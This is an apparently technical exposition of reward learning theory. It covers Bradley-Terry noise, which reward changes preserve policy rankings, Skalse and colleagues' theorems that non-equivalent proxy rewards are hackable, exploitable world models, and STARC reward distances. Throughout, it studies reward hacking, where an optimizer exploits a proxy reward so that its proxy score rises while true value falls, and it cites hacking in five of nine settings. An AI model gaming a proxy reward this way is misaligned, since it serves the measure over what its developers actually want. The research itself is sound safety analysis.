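The travel example shows why error-free comparisons can fail when chance is involved. Three complete runs are possible. The detour returns 4.7, a successful shortcut returns 4, and a shortcut with a slip returns 4 + 0.9 · 3 = 6.7. If a proxy gives a reward of 13 for the slip instead of 4, that run returns 15.7. The three runs keep their order, so an annotator who never errs gives the same answers under both rewards. But the shortcut's value rises from 4.54 to 6.34, which puts it ahead of the detour.

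Error-free comparisons sometimes reveal the relative sizes of rewards, because a return is a discounted sum of rewards. Suppose that an environment has a single state and two actions, which earn 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice earns as much as taking the second action once. If annotators report this tie, they reveal the ratio of the two rewards, and the only change that preserves this ratio is scaling. In a different environment, where the first step earns a positive reward and all later steps earn nothing, comparisons reveal only that the first reward is positive. How much the order of fragments reveals about the sizes of rewards therefore depends on which sums annotators can compare in that environment.

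### Why errors can be informative

In practice annotators disagree and make mistakes. The usual model of this is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Research on reinforcement learning also calls it Boltzmann noise. If two runs have returns G(A) and G(B), the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(A) − G(B)))).

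With β = 1, an annotator prefers the better run 73% of the time if the difference is 1, and 88% of the time if it is 2. Solving for the difference gives

G(A) − G(B) = (1/β) · log(P / (1 − P)),

so the error rate reveals how far apart the runs are. In the travel example, annotators would prefer the slip to the detour 88% of the time under the true reward and 99.998% of the time under the proxy that pays 13. The two rewards, which error-free comparisons could not tell apart, now produce different data.

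Comparisons between fragments recover the whole reward. An annotator can compare a single step with no step at all, which has a return of zero, and the formula then gives the reward for that step. If annotators prefer the step 88% of the time, its reward is 2. A complete run can only be compared with another complete run, so these comparisons reveal only the differences between returns. A constant shared by all runs stays unknown, but it doesn't change the ranking of policies.

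For language models, annotators usually compare only responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own unknown constant. These constants don't affect the ranking of models, since every model answers every prompt, but they do affect comparisons of scores across prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that learned utilities are comparable only between items that similar comparisons connect. If annotators compare poems with poems and recipes with recipes, a developer can't conclude that a poem with a score of 3 is better than a recipe with a score of 2.

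Even if annotators never err, their preferences between gambles determine the returns of complete runs only up to a positive scale and a shift. Skalse and colleagues show that the corresponding changes to single-step rewards are exactly scaling and shaping. These preferences provide more information than is needed to order policies, because they also identify which next state the reward belongs to.

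The results about noise need exact frequencies, which are hard to get when one run is much better. With β = 1, annotators pick the worse run about 17 times in a million if the difference is 11 and about 6 times in a million if it is 12. No realistic dataset could separate the two. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) find a similar limit in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They prove that a neural network trained on enough Bradley-Terry comparisons converges to the true reward up to a constant, but their error bound for reward differences divides by p(1 − p), where p is close to the preference probability. The bound becomes useless as p approaches 1, so they conclude that annotators should compare responses that are fairly close in reward.

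### Whether an increasing transformation of the reward is enough

Sun and colleagues also argue that developers do not need the Bradley-Terry model, because learning the reward up to any monotonic transformation is enough to find good responses. They require the learned reward to score the better pair higher for any two prompt-response pairs. The learned reward then equals h(r), where r is the true reward and h is a strictly increasing function. This condition is stricter than the one for a rank-preserving proxy, because the order must also hold between responses to different prompts.

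They limit the claim to settings "such as sampling-based optimization, and contextual bandits". The claim holds for best-of-n sampling because the highest of n scores stays the highest after any increasing transformation. In a contextual bandit, the system sees a situation, takes one action and receives one reward, with no later consequences. The claim holds there too if the system can choose the best action separately in every situation.

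Preserving the order of responses is not enough once the system has to trade one prompt off against another, as in the earlier example with two prompts, even if the order is also right across prompts. Suppose that the bad and good responses have true rewards of 0 and 1 on one prompt and 10 and 20 on another, and that the proxy scores them 0, 10, 11 and 12. The order is right, but a model that can answer only one prompt well will choose the first, where the proxy gain is 10 instead of 1 and the true gain is 1 instead of 10. Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses across prompts because larger differences lead to fewer labelling errors, but this does not solve the problem if developers keep only the order. The travel example shows the same failure when outcomes depend on chance, since raising the payment for a slip was an increasing transformation of the returns.

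Developers also have to learn the order from imperfect labels. Sun and colleagues define order consistency as the probability that the reward model's ordering agrees with the annotation. They prove that if the model agrees with annotators at least 1 − δε of the time, and the annotators are reliable enough on all but a share κ of the pairs, the model orders at least 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of the pairs as the true reward does. For this bound to exceed one half, the agreement has to be above 98%. In the paper's example with normally distributed rewards, annotators label between 67% and 84% of the pairs correctly, depending on their ability and on how much the responses differ. No reward model can reliably agree with such labels 98% of the time, so the theorem does not cover these cases.

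A low training loss does not guarantee the right order either. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) consider a pair of responses so similar that every model in the class gives them nearly the same score. A model that scores all responses 0 has a logistic loss of 0.693 on this pair. If the largest possible score difference is 0.01, the best model has a loss of 0.688. The first model is therefore within 0.005 of the best possible loss, although it ranks neither response above the other. Mohri and Zhong prove that when a model class has such pairs, as they say neural networks generally do, no bound on the ranking error that depends only on the excess loss can be informative for every distribution of data.

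This is a worst case in which all the data consist of near-duplicates, and misranking those often does little harm. Misranking becomes serious if a small change in wording makes a large difference to the true reward. To address this, Mohri and Zhong require a minimum gap between the two scores, which is smaller for responses with similar meanings. In their experiments, the resulting version of DPO won 58.5% of head-to-head comparisons.

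### If the noise model is wrong

Developers can infer the sizes of reward differences from annotators' error rates only if they know how annotators err. Assuming the wrong β is harmless if the value is the same for all pairs, because the mistake only scales all the differences by the same positive factor.

The shape of the noise matters more. As Sun and colleagues explain, the Bradley-Terry formula follows if each annotator adds a personal bias to the two rewards and the difference between the biases has a logistic distribution. A normal distribution would be just as natural and gives a different formula. Suppose outcome A is better than C by 3, B is better than C by 1, and the difference between the biases is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Annotators then prefer A to C 99.87% of the time and B to C 84.1% of the time. A developer who applies the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1 to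 these frequencies infers differences of 6.6 and 1.67. Measured relative to C, a gamble that yields A with a probability of 30% and C otherwise then seems better than getting B for certain (1.98 to 1.67), but it is worse under the true reward (0.9 to 1).

The error can be much larger if β varies from pair to pair. An annotator who prefers one response 88% of the time may be attending fully to a reward difference of 2, or a tenth as closely to a difference of 20. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparison frequencies alone cannot separate these explanations. If attention can vary freely between pairs, any reward that puts each pair in the right order (and ties exactly where annotators are evenly split) fits the data perfectly, so the frequencies contain no information about how large the differences are. If annotators also have default leanings that can vary between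 pairs, any reward fits, including one with the order reversed. To remove the ambiguity, developers need an outside restriction on attention and defaults, or a different kind of data. More comparisons, a larger model or a prior over rewards would not remove it.

Another version of the problem arises when the noise depends on the response. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response an average reward and a standard deviation, and shows that multiplying all of them by the same positive number leaves every comparison probability unchanged. Using one factor for all responses doesn't change the ranking of policies. But if annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, the factor can be 10 on one prompt and 1 on another without changing any comparison probability, and this can change which model is best. The paper's solution is to also collect data on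 how likely each response is to exceed two fixed quality thresholds, which makes it possible to determine both the averages and the standard deviations.

Rewards inferred from demonstrations are equally sensitive to assumptions about the expert. Suppose a developer assumes the expert chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ). Skalse and Abate show that the inferred reward is then certain to order policies correctly only if the expert behaves this way, possibly with a different β. To get only the optimal policies right, it is enough that the expert tries every action and takes the best ones most often. If the developer instead assumes that the expert is flawless, no departure from that assumption is safe.

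### Moving the reward to a new environment

Of the three harmless changes, redistribution depends on the environment's transition probabilities and shaping depends on its discount factor. A reward that ranks all policies correctly where it was learned may therefore rank some of them incorrectly after a small change to either.

In the travel example, suppose the chance of a slip rises from 20% to 25%. The true value of the shortcut becomes 4.675, still below the detour's 4.7. But the redistributed reward, which gives 20 for a slip, now values the shortcut at 5.675 and ranks it above the detour. The shaped reward still ranks the two routes correctly after this change, but not if the discount factor rises from 0.9 to 0.95, because the rewards it adds for entering and leaving Middle cancel only at 0.9. The true values are then 4.85 for the detour and 4.57 for the shortcut, while the shaped reward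 gives 4.35 and 4.47.

A theorem by Skalse and colleagues shows how bad the first problem can get. Take any reward, any two sets of transition probabilities, and any target numbers L(s, a). Some redistribution of the reward is equivalent to it in the old environment and has exactly the averages L(s, a) in the new one, for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed. The proof solves two linear equations for each such state and action. To make the shortcut look terrible in the new environment, for instance, we can look for payments x for success and y for a slip such that

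0.8x + 0.2y = 4 and 0.75x + 0.25y = −100.

The solution is x = 420 and y = −1,660. Any two different probability distributions give equations we can solve, however similar they are.

Skalse and Abate define a distance between the policy orderings of two rewards. They prove that after any change in transition probabilities, however small, every group of rewards that were equivalent in the old environment contains pairs whose distance in the new one is the maximum possible, or arbitrarily close to it. They illustrate this with a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Suppose that one reward gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move. Both average 1 on the slippery grid. If the agent stops slipping, going right still gets 1 under the first reward but gets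 −1 under the second.

These are worst cases, and the shortcut example suggests that the effect is smaller when payments for the same action can't differ much. The average reward changed by 104 while the slip probability changed by only 0.05, so the two payments had to differ by 104/0.05 = 2,080. If developers know that payments for the same action never differ by more than 40, the same change of environment can shift the average by at most 40 × 0.05 = 2. Redistribution disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action, but developers can assume this only if the true reward has that form.

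The theorem applies to data that cannot reveal redistribution, such as demonstrations. Comparisons of complete runs with Boltzmann noise can reveal it, because annotators see where each run went. If the noise model is right and the discount factor stays the same, a reward learned from such comparisons keeps its policy ordering when the transition probabilities change, as long as no new transitions become possible. Preferences between gambles have the same advantage.

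Two rewards can rank policies the same way under all transition probabilities even if no combination of shaping and scaling turns one into the other. Skalse and Abate gave an example in their 2023 paper and repeated it in 2024. Only one action in one state earns anything. Under the first reward, it earns 1 if the agent stays in that state and 0.5 if it moves to a second state, and under the other reward these numbers are swapped. If the action always leads to some third state, it earns nothing under either reward, so all policies tie. Otherwise, the action's average reward is positive under both, so both rank policies by how often they take it.

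The two rewards differ by scaling and redistribution in each environment, but the scaling factor varies between environments. It is 0.5 if the agent always stays and 2 if it always moves. Only shaping and scaling are permissible if the two rewards must also agree on every gamble over runs from the same starting state, including gambles that no policy could produce in any environment. Skalse and Abate leave open exactly which rewards agree under all transition probabilities.

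## Proxies that never rank two policies in reverse

Few proxies match the true reward up to scaling, shaping and redistribution. Developers might settle for a proxy that misses some differences between policies, as long as it never ranks two of them in reverse. Letter grades, for example, treat exam marks of 81% and 89% alike but never put the weaker exam above the stronger one. Skalse and colleagues found that whether a proxy reward can have this property depends on which policies the optimizer can choose from.

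### Ties, reversals and simplifications

The definitions compare two rewards, R₁ and R₂, on a given set of policies in a given environment. J₁ and J₂ are a policy's values under R₁ and R₂, respectively.

- The rewards are *hackable* if the set contains policies π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′). Otherwise they are *unhackable*.
- They are *equivalent* if they rank the policies in the same order, including ties.
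- A reward is *trivial* if it gives every policy in the set the same value.
- R₂ is a *simplification* of R₁ if it turns at least one strict ranking into a tie, keeps all existing ties and reverses nothing.

The table shows the values of four policies under a true reward and four possible proxies.

| Policy | True value | Equivalent proxy | Simplification | Unhackable, but not a simplification | Hackable proxy |
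|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The third proxy breaks the tie between C and D, so it is not a simplification. It is still unhackable, since moving between two equally good policies does no harm.

A simplification of a simplification never reverses the original ranking, so developers can safely simplify a reward in several stages. They can't chain unhackable proxies in the same way, because a constant reward is unhackable with respect to every reward, including two that rank every pair of policies in opposite orders.

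### The cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room has its own reward, so [1, 1.5, 2] means 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen. The proxy reward is 1 for every room.

| Rooms cleaned | Proxy [1, 1, 1] | True reward [1, 1.5, 2] | True reward [1, 1.5, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|
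| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| All three | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

With a true reward of [1, 1.5, 2], the proxy is unhackable. Cleaning two rooms is always better than cleaning one, because the worst pair is worth 2.5 and the best single room is worth 2. The proxy becomes hackable once the kitchen is worth more than 2.5, the combined value of the attic and bedroom. If the kitchen is worth 3, for example, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom above the kitchen alone, by 2 to 1, but the true reward ranks the kitchen higher, by 3 to 2.5.

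Leaving a room out of the reward can also make the proxy hackable. If all three rooms are truly worth 1, the proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable but [1, 0, 0] is not, because it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together. Roughly, the details a proxy omits must not matter more in total than any single detail it keeps. Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule that covers all cases, so a developer has to check every pair of room combinations, which means 28 pairs for three rooms and about 550 billion for twenty.

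Ignoring one detail can force a developer to ignore others. A proxy that gives the same reward for cleaning everything as for cleaning everything except the attic must assign the attic a reward of 0, so it ignores the attic in every other combination too. If the true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are [1, 1.5, 2], the proxy [0, 1.5, 2] ranks cleaning the kitchen above cleaning the attic and bedroom, reversing the true order. The proxy [0, 1, 1] avoids reversals only because it also ignores the difference between the bedroom and the kitchen.

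### Why random choice rules out safe simplifications

This assumes that the robot picks its rooms with certainty. If it can also act at random, the safe proxy in the table is no longer safe. Suppose the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2] and the proxy is [1, 1, 1]. One policy always cleans only the kitchen, which is worth 2 under the true reward and 1 under the proxy. Another always cleans the attic and also cleans the bedroom 10% of the time, which is worth 1.15 under the true reward and 1.1 under the proxy. The proxy therefore ranks the worse policy higher.

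Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues shows that if a set of policies contains an open subset, any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on the set are equivalent on it. A subset is open if, for each policy in it, every small enough change to the action probabilities gives another policy in the subset. The set of all policies that give every action a positive probability is open, so the theorem applies to the set of all policies.

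The theorem depends on values being expected returns. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse's later blog post about the paper, points out that simplifications are easy to find among functions in general. For example, tanh(x) increases everywhere, while ReLU(x) is 0 for negative x and equal to x otherwise. ReLU therefore ranks all negative numbers as equal but never reverses the order given by tanh.

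We can prove the theorem by constructing a reversal.

1. Moving from one policy to another changes the visit counts by some vector d. Value is linear in visit counts, so the two values change by R₁ · d and R₂ · d. Not every d is possible, because an agent can be in a state only if it started there or arrived from somewhere. This gives one equation per state. With |S| states and |A| actions, |S|(|A| − 1) independent directions remain.
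2. In an open set, every small step in these directions leads to another policy in the set. The new policy's probability of taking action a in state s is simply the visit count for a in s divided by the total count for s.
3. Let r₁ and r₂ be the parts of the two reward vectors that lie along the possible directions. Neither is zero, since the rewards are non-trivial. If they point the same way, one is a positive multiple of the other, so the rewards are equivalent.
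4. If there is an angle θ between them, take d = r₁/|r₁| − r₂/|r₂|. A small step along d changes the first value in proportion to |r₁|(1 − cos θ), which is positive, and the second in proportion to −|r₂|(1 − cos θ), which is negative. The old and new policies are therefore a reversal.

This angle also appears in the regret bound of Karwowski and colleagues. Theorem 1 doesn't depend on the angle's size, so an angle of 1° is enough to make a proxy hackable.

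The earlier outcomes A, B and C had true rewards of 10, 9 and 0 and proxy rewards of 10, 1 and 0. If a policy just chooses among them, its visit counts are the three probabilities, which must sum to 1. Subtracting each set's average reward gives r₁ = (3.67, 2.67, −6.33) and r₂ = (6.33, −2.67, −3.67), which are about 50° apart. The direction d moves probability in equal amounts from A and C to B. Moving one percentage point from each raises the true value by 0.08 and lowers the proxy value by 0.08. An optimizer following the proxy would do the opposite.

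If policies can also depend on the past, there is a shorter proof that resembles the von Neumann-Morgenstern method of measuring utility. For an unhackable, non-trivial pair, some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. A mixture follows the best policy for the whole run with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. Under the true reward, any other policy is as good as the mixture with λ = α, and under the proxy it is as good as the mixture with λ = β. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them is better than the policy under one reward and worse under the other. An unhackable pair must therefore have α = β for every policy, which makes the rewards equivalent.

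This shorter proof doesn't work for policies without memory, because they can't carry out the mixture. In a hallway, an agent that flips one coin and then always goes left or always goes right will reach an end. An agent without memory would have to flip again at every step and would wander back and forth.

### Near-optimal and nearly deterministic policies

The theorem still applies if we compare only near-optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones. A developer might choose the first restriction because a good optimizer should leave bad policies behind, and the second because trained policies may be nearly deterministic, with only a little random exploration. The theorem applies in both cases because the set of policies within ε of the optimum contains an open subset for any ε > 0, and so does the set of policies that take some action with a probability of at least δ in every state,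 for any δ < 1.

The A, B and C example shows both cases at once. Suppose one policy picks A 98% of the time and B and C 1% each, while another picks A 98.5% of the time and C 1.5%. Both are nearly deterministic and within 0.2 of the optimum under either reward. The second policy has the higher proxy value (9.85 versus 9.81) but the lower true value (9.85 versus 9.89).

Skalse's later post says that the theorem also covers the set of policies sufficiently close to a given base policy. Keeping a trained policy close to its base policy therefore can't make a hackable pair of rewards unhackable. By the proof above, if both rewards are non-trivial and the proxy never ranks two policies in reverse within some open region, however small, it must rank all policies correctly.

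Such restrictions can still limit the loss in true value. In the example, true values differ by at most 0.2 among policies whose proxy value is within 0.2 of the optimum, whereas choosing the one with the higher proxy value from any two policies can lower the true value by almost 8.

### Finite sets of policies

Skalse and colleagues prove a different result for an optimizer that can choose only from a finite list of policies, such as the deterministic policies of a finite environment. In that case, every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it (Theorem 2). The proof starts with a proxy equal to the true reward and gradually turns it into its negative, avoiding trivial rewards on the way. By the end, every strict ranking has reversed. Since the list is finite, there is a first moment when a strict ranking becomes a tie, and at that moment no ranking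 has reversed yet.

The original theorem requires only two policies with different visit counts, which is not enough. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer et al., 2026) shows that the visit counts must also not all lie on one line. Suppose three policies differ only in how often they clean the kitchen, with one doing so 0% of the time, one 50% and one 100%. Any reward for the kitchen ranks them in increasing order, in decreasing order or all equal, so a proxy that ties two of them ties all three. The same is true of any two policies, because two points always lie on a line. Bhamidipaty and colleagues consider the correction minor, and the original proof works once the condition is added.

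In a later post, Skalse doubts that Theorem 2 will help much in practice, because it essentially relies on changing the true reward so slightly that no ranking on the finite list reverses. We can see this with the same true rewards of 10, 9 and 0 for A, B and C. The proxy also gives A 10 and C 0, and we vary only its score for B.

| Probabilities that policies may use | Proxy scores for B without reversals |
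|---|---|
| 0% or 100% | 0 to 10 |
| Multiples of 50% | 5 to 10 |
| Multiples of 10% | 8.89 to 10 |
| Multiples of 1% | 8.99 to 9.01 |
| Any | Exactly 9 |

The proxy only has to keep B between A and C when policies are deterministic. If policies can instead choose actions with whole-percentage probabilities, there are still only finitely many policies, but the proxy has to be almost exactly right.

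### Which policy orderings a reward can produce

Even with a finite list of policies, rewards can't produce every ordering. Skalse and colleagues give an example that we can picture as two rooms. The agent starts in the left or right room with equal probability and chooses which room to be in at each later step. The discount factor is 0.5. There are four deterministic policies: always go left, always go right, stay put, and switch rooms every time. These have 24 possible strict orderings, but rewards can produce only 12 of them.

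The reason is a fixed relation between the visit counts. The left policy has a count of 1.5 for remaining in the left room and 0.5 for crossing into it, and the right policy is its mirror image. The stay policy has a count of 1 for remaining in each room, and the switch policy has a count of 1 for crossing in each direction. For any reward, therefore,

J(left) + J(right) = 1.5 · J(stay) + 0.5 · J(switch).

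The left and right policies cannot both be better than the other two, or both worse, which excludes eight orderings. The unequal weights exclude four more, such as left > switch > right > stay. If we shift the rewards so that the stay policy is worth 0, the values of the left and right policies add up to half the value of the switch policy. The right policy is worth more than 0 in this ordering, so the left policy must be worth less than the switch policy.

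Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, derived a general count long before research on reward hacking. He imagined a judge who ranks n paintings by a weighted average of d numerical attributes. The number of possible rankings, Q(n, d), follows the rule

Q(n + 1, d) = Q(n, d) + n · Q(n, d − 1),

provided that the paintings' attributes have no special alignment. The four policies lie in a plane, so d = 2 and Q(4, 2) = 12. We can check this by turning the reward vector through a full circle in that plane. Each of the six pairs of policies swaps places twice, and no two pairs swap at the same moment, so the ordering changes 12 times. For ten policies in a plane, the formula gives only 90 of the 3,628,800 orderings.

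The same picture shows which ties are possible. Each ordering holds over an arc of the circle, and at each end of the arc one pair ties. In the ordering left < stay < right < switch, the left and stay policies can tie. For example, a reward of 0 for remaining in the left room, 1 for remaining in the right room, 3 for crossing to the right and 2 for crossing to the left gives the four policies values of 1, 1, 3 and 5, in that order. Another reward can make the right and switch policies tie. The stay and right policies cannot tie on their own, because the relation above would then put the left policy halfway between them and the switch policy, but the ordering puts it lowest.

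Theorem 3 of Skalse and colleagues is a test for whether a reward has a non-trivial simplification on a finite set.

1. Group the policies that have the same value.
2. Within each group, subtract one policy's visit counts from those of the others. Count the independent directions among all these differences and call the number D′.
3. Let D be the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the visit counts, such as 1 for a line or 2 for a plane.
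4. A non-trivial simplification exists if and only if D′ ≤ D − 2.

A simplification has to keep every existing tie, so its reward vector must be perpendicular to D′ directions, which leaves D − D′ dimensions. If one dimension remains, the vector can only grow, shrink to zero or reverse. If two remain, it can turn until a new tie appears.

The paper describes D as the number of linearly independent visit-count vectors. That number is one too high, because the flat space never contains the origin. With it, the test would allow a second tie in the two-room example, although the paper finds that making three of the four policies equal makes all four equal. The paper's corollary that any reward without ties has a non-trivial simplification fails when there are only two policies, for the same reason that Theorem 2 does.

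For the cleaning robot, D is 3. The true reward [1, 1.5, 2] has no ties, so D′ is 0 and a simplification such as [1, 1, 1] exists. If all rooms are worth the same, the ties among single rooms already give D′ = 2, so no non-trivial simplification exists. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is still unhackable in that case, because an unhackable proxy can break ties in the true reward.

Some infinite policy sets contain no open subset, so they fall between these cases. Suppose a proxy scores A, B and C as 10, 0 and 0, while their true rewards are 10, 9 and 0. If the policy set consists of A for certain and every mixture of B and C, the proxy is a simplification. If it consists of B for certain and every mixture of A and C, the proxy prefers a 50% chance of A to a certain B, which reverses their true order. Skalse and colleagues give one example of each kind but no general rule.

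### Errors about the environment

An optimizer with a perfect reward can also go wrong if it mispredicts how the environment responds. Many systems plan with a world model, a learned approximation of the environment's transition probabilities. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call two transition models exploitable if, under the same reward, they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders.

In the earlier travel example, the shortcut is worth 4 + 2.7p, where p is the chance of a slip, and the detour is worth 4.7. If the true chance is 20%, the shortcut is worth 4.54, so the detour is better. But with a world model in which the chance is 30%, the shortcut's estimated value is 4.81, which ranks it above the detour.

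The impossibility result also holds for transition models. Any two transition models that are non-trivial and not equivalent are exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open subset. The set of near-optimal policies and the set of nearly deterministic policies are both examples.

The proof has to change because value is not linear in the transition probabilities, and each model produces its own visit counts. Bhamidipaty and colleagues instead compare gradients, which show how each value changes with the policy's action probabilities. If the gradients at some policy do not point the same way, some small change to the policy raises one value and lowers the other. If they point the same way throughout an open region, the two models rank all policies identically. This holds because a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, and such functions cannot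 be aligned in one region and misaligned in another. The argument also covers errors in the reward, so it gives a second proof of Theorem 1.

Every exploitable pair of transition models has a counterpart in reward hacking. If the true model ranks policy π above π′ and another model reverses them, we can produce the same reversal by keeping the true model and using a proxy reward equal to the visit counts of π′ minus those of π. The converse is false, because if the reward depends only on the action and each policy acts the same way in every state, all transition models rank the policies identically, but a wrong reward can still reverse them.

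Theorem 2 has no counterpart for world models. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe a task with two states, each with one action that earns 1 and one that earns nothing. One policy takes the rewarded action in both states, a second in only one, and a third in neither. They rank in that order, from best to worst, whatever the transition probabilities are. Every pair of transition models is therefore equivalent, so no pair can be unexploitable without being equivalent. This example rules out a general guarantee, but it isn't alarming, since no error in the world model could change the ranking. Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave open which tasks and finite sets of policies do allow a pair that is unexploitable but not equivalent.

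They also propose a weaker requirement. Two models are ε-exploitable if they disagree about some pair of policies and each model sees a difference of more than ε. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the two models' predictions for any state and action. This distance is the most by which they can disagree about the probability of any event at the next step. The models are not ε-exploitable on any set of policies if the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

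H = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With ε = 1 and δ = 1%, the safe horizon H is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps with the same ε requires δ = 0.01%, a hundredfold improvement in accuracy, partly because a fixed ε becomes stricter as returns grow with the horizon. If ε instead stays at one-eleventh of the highest possible return, a tenfold improvement is enough.

The proof first bounds the difference between a single policy's values under the two models. Call this bound B. If the models rank two policies in opposite orders, the gaps between the policies' values under each model add up to at most 2B, so the gaps can't both exceed ε if B is at most ε. Within the safe horizon, the bound also keeps the true loss below 2ε. The definition alone doesn't guarantee this, because it allows a small predicted gain to come with a large true loss when only one of the gaps exceeds ε.

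No better bound is possible without further assumptions, but the reversals in typical cases can be much smaller. In two exploitable examples with γ = 0.9, Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the theorem's bounds were 8.79 and 8.52.

### Objections to the definition

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. One objection is that the definition is symmetric, so it counts a reversal whichever of the two policies training starts from. Suppose a robot is learning to wash dishes. Solving climate change would earn a low proxy reward and a high true reward, so it forms a reversal with ordinary dishwashing. This reversal is harmless in practice, because training never starts from a policy that solves climate change, and the robot is very unlikely to learn one.

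Restricting the definition to sequences of policies in which the proxy value rises would not change it, since the two policies in any reversal already form such a sequence. Skalse and colleagues also argue that *simple* behaviors with a low proxy reward and a high true reward are a real concern. An optimizer may find these behaviors early in training, which leads developers to trust the proxy, and the optimizer may then move on to worse ones. They suggest that future work should weight reversals by how likely an optimizer is to encounter them.

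The definition also ignores the size of a reversal, so a loss of 0.04 counts the same as a loss of 8. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting a reversal only if the true values differ by more than some ε, but prove nothing about this version. Laidlaw and colleagues consider unhackability clearly too restrictive as a test of whether a proxy is reasonable, and require only that the proxy and true rewards correlate under a reference policy.

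Finally, even if a proxy ranks some pair of policies in reverse, that reversal may never occur in training. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that hackability does not show whether the trained policy is beneficial, detrimental or catastrophic. Skalse and colleagues agree that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked, and they call for experiments on when hacking happens. They cite earlier work in which optimizing hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

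### What the theorem makes necessary

A guarantee that covers every pair of policies in an open set requires a useful proxy to order policies exactly as the true reward does. By Skalse and Abate's result, such a proxy can differ from the true reward only by scaling, shaping and redistribution. This also applies to rewards for narrow tasks. Skalse and colleagues point out that a cleaning reward that leaves out everything else people value will rank some policies in the opposite order from a reward that includes those values, so it will sometimes favor the worse policy overall.

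They conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so "cannot be safely optimized". This goes further than the theorem, which shows only that we can't guarantee there will be no reversals. A particular training run can still improve the true value at every step, depending on the path the optimizer takes. They advise developers to use a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validate the policy itself before deploying it, and this advice doesn't depend on the stronger claim.

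The theorem does not quantify how much true value a nearly correct proxy can lose. It also does not cover environments with infinitely many states or actions, or rewards that depend on more of the past than the current state and action.

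## Distances between rewards that bound the loss

Almost every useful proxy ranks some policies in the wrong order, so developers need to know how much true value they can lose as a result. They can use a distance between rewards to estimate this, provided that a small distance guarantees a small loss.

Let J₁(π) be the true value of a policy π and J₂(π) its proxy value. The worst-case regret is the largest drop in true value, J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂), over all moves from a policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that do not lower the proxy value, divided by the gap between the best and worst true values. These moves include those between policies that the proxy ranks equally, so a proxy that gives every policy the same value has a worst-case regret of 100%, even though it is unhackable.

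### Why numerical distance fails

The L2 distance between two rewards, which treats each as a list of numbers and takes the square root of the sum of squared differences, does not track the policy ordering. If outcomes A, B and C have rewards of 10, 9 and 0, multiplying them all by 100 gives a reward with the same ordering at a distance of about 1,332. The rewards (0.1, 0.09, 0) and (−0.1, −0.09, 0) rank all policies in opposite orders, yet they are only 0.27 apart. Shaping and redistribution can also make the L2 distance as large as we like without changing the ordering.

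### Building a STARC distance

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), short for "standardised reward comparison", defines a family of distances that standardize both rewards before comparing them. Computing each distance takes three steps.

1. *Remove shaping and redistribution.* A linear function turns each reward into a standard version, which is the same for two rewards exactly when they differ only by shaping and redistribution.
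2. *Normalize.* Dividing the standard version by its size removes positive scaling. If the standard version is zero everywhere, it stays as it is.
3. *Measure.* The distance between the two normalized rewards can be the L2 distance or any other distance that agrees with it up to constant factors.

One method for the first step is value-adjusted levelling (VAL). We fix any policy and work out V(s), its expected return from each state s. The new reward for action a in state s is the average of

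R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)

over the possible next states s′. This is the amount by which taking action a once, and following the fixed policy afterwards, beats following the fixed policy throughout. Averaging removes redistribution. Shaping cancels because adding a potential Φ to the reward lowers V(s) by exactly Φ(s).

In the travel example, the detour is worth 4.7, the shortcut is worth 4.54 and giving up is worth 1. If the fixed policy picks each a third of the time, V(Start) is 3.41. The new rewards are 1.29, 1.13 and −2.41, with 0 for the step from Middle to End. Their L2 length is 2.96, so the normalized rewards are 0.435, 0.381 and −0.816. The shaped version of this reward, with 11 for the detour and −7 for the last step, gives the same three normalized rewards.

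The proxy that rewards a slip with 13 instead of 4 raises the value of the shortcut to 6.34. The same steps give 0.178, 0.601 and −0.779, at a distance of 0.34 from the true reward, where the largest possible distance is 2. The table compares this proxy with four others.

| Proxy | Ranking of the three options | Distance | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped version of the true reward | Detour, shortcut, give up | 0 | 0% |
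| Pays 5 for a slip | Shortcut, detour, give up | 0.05 | 5% |
| Pays 13 for a slip | Shortcut, detour, give up | 0.34 | 34% |
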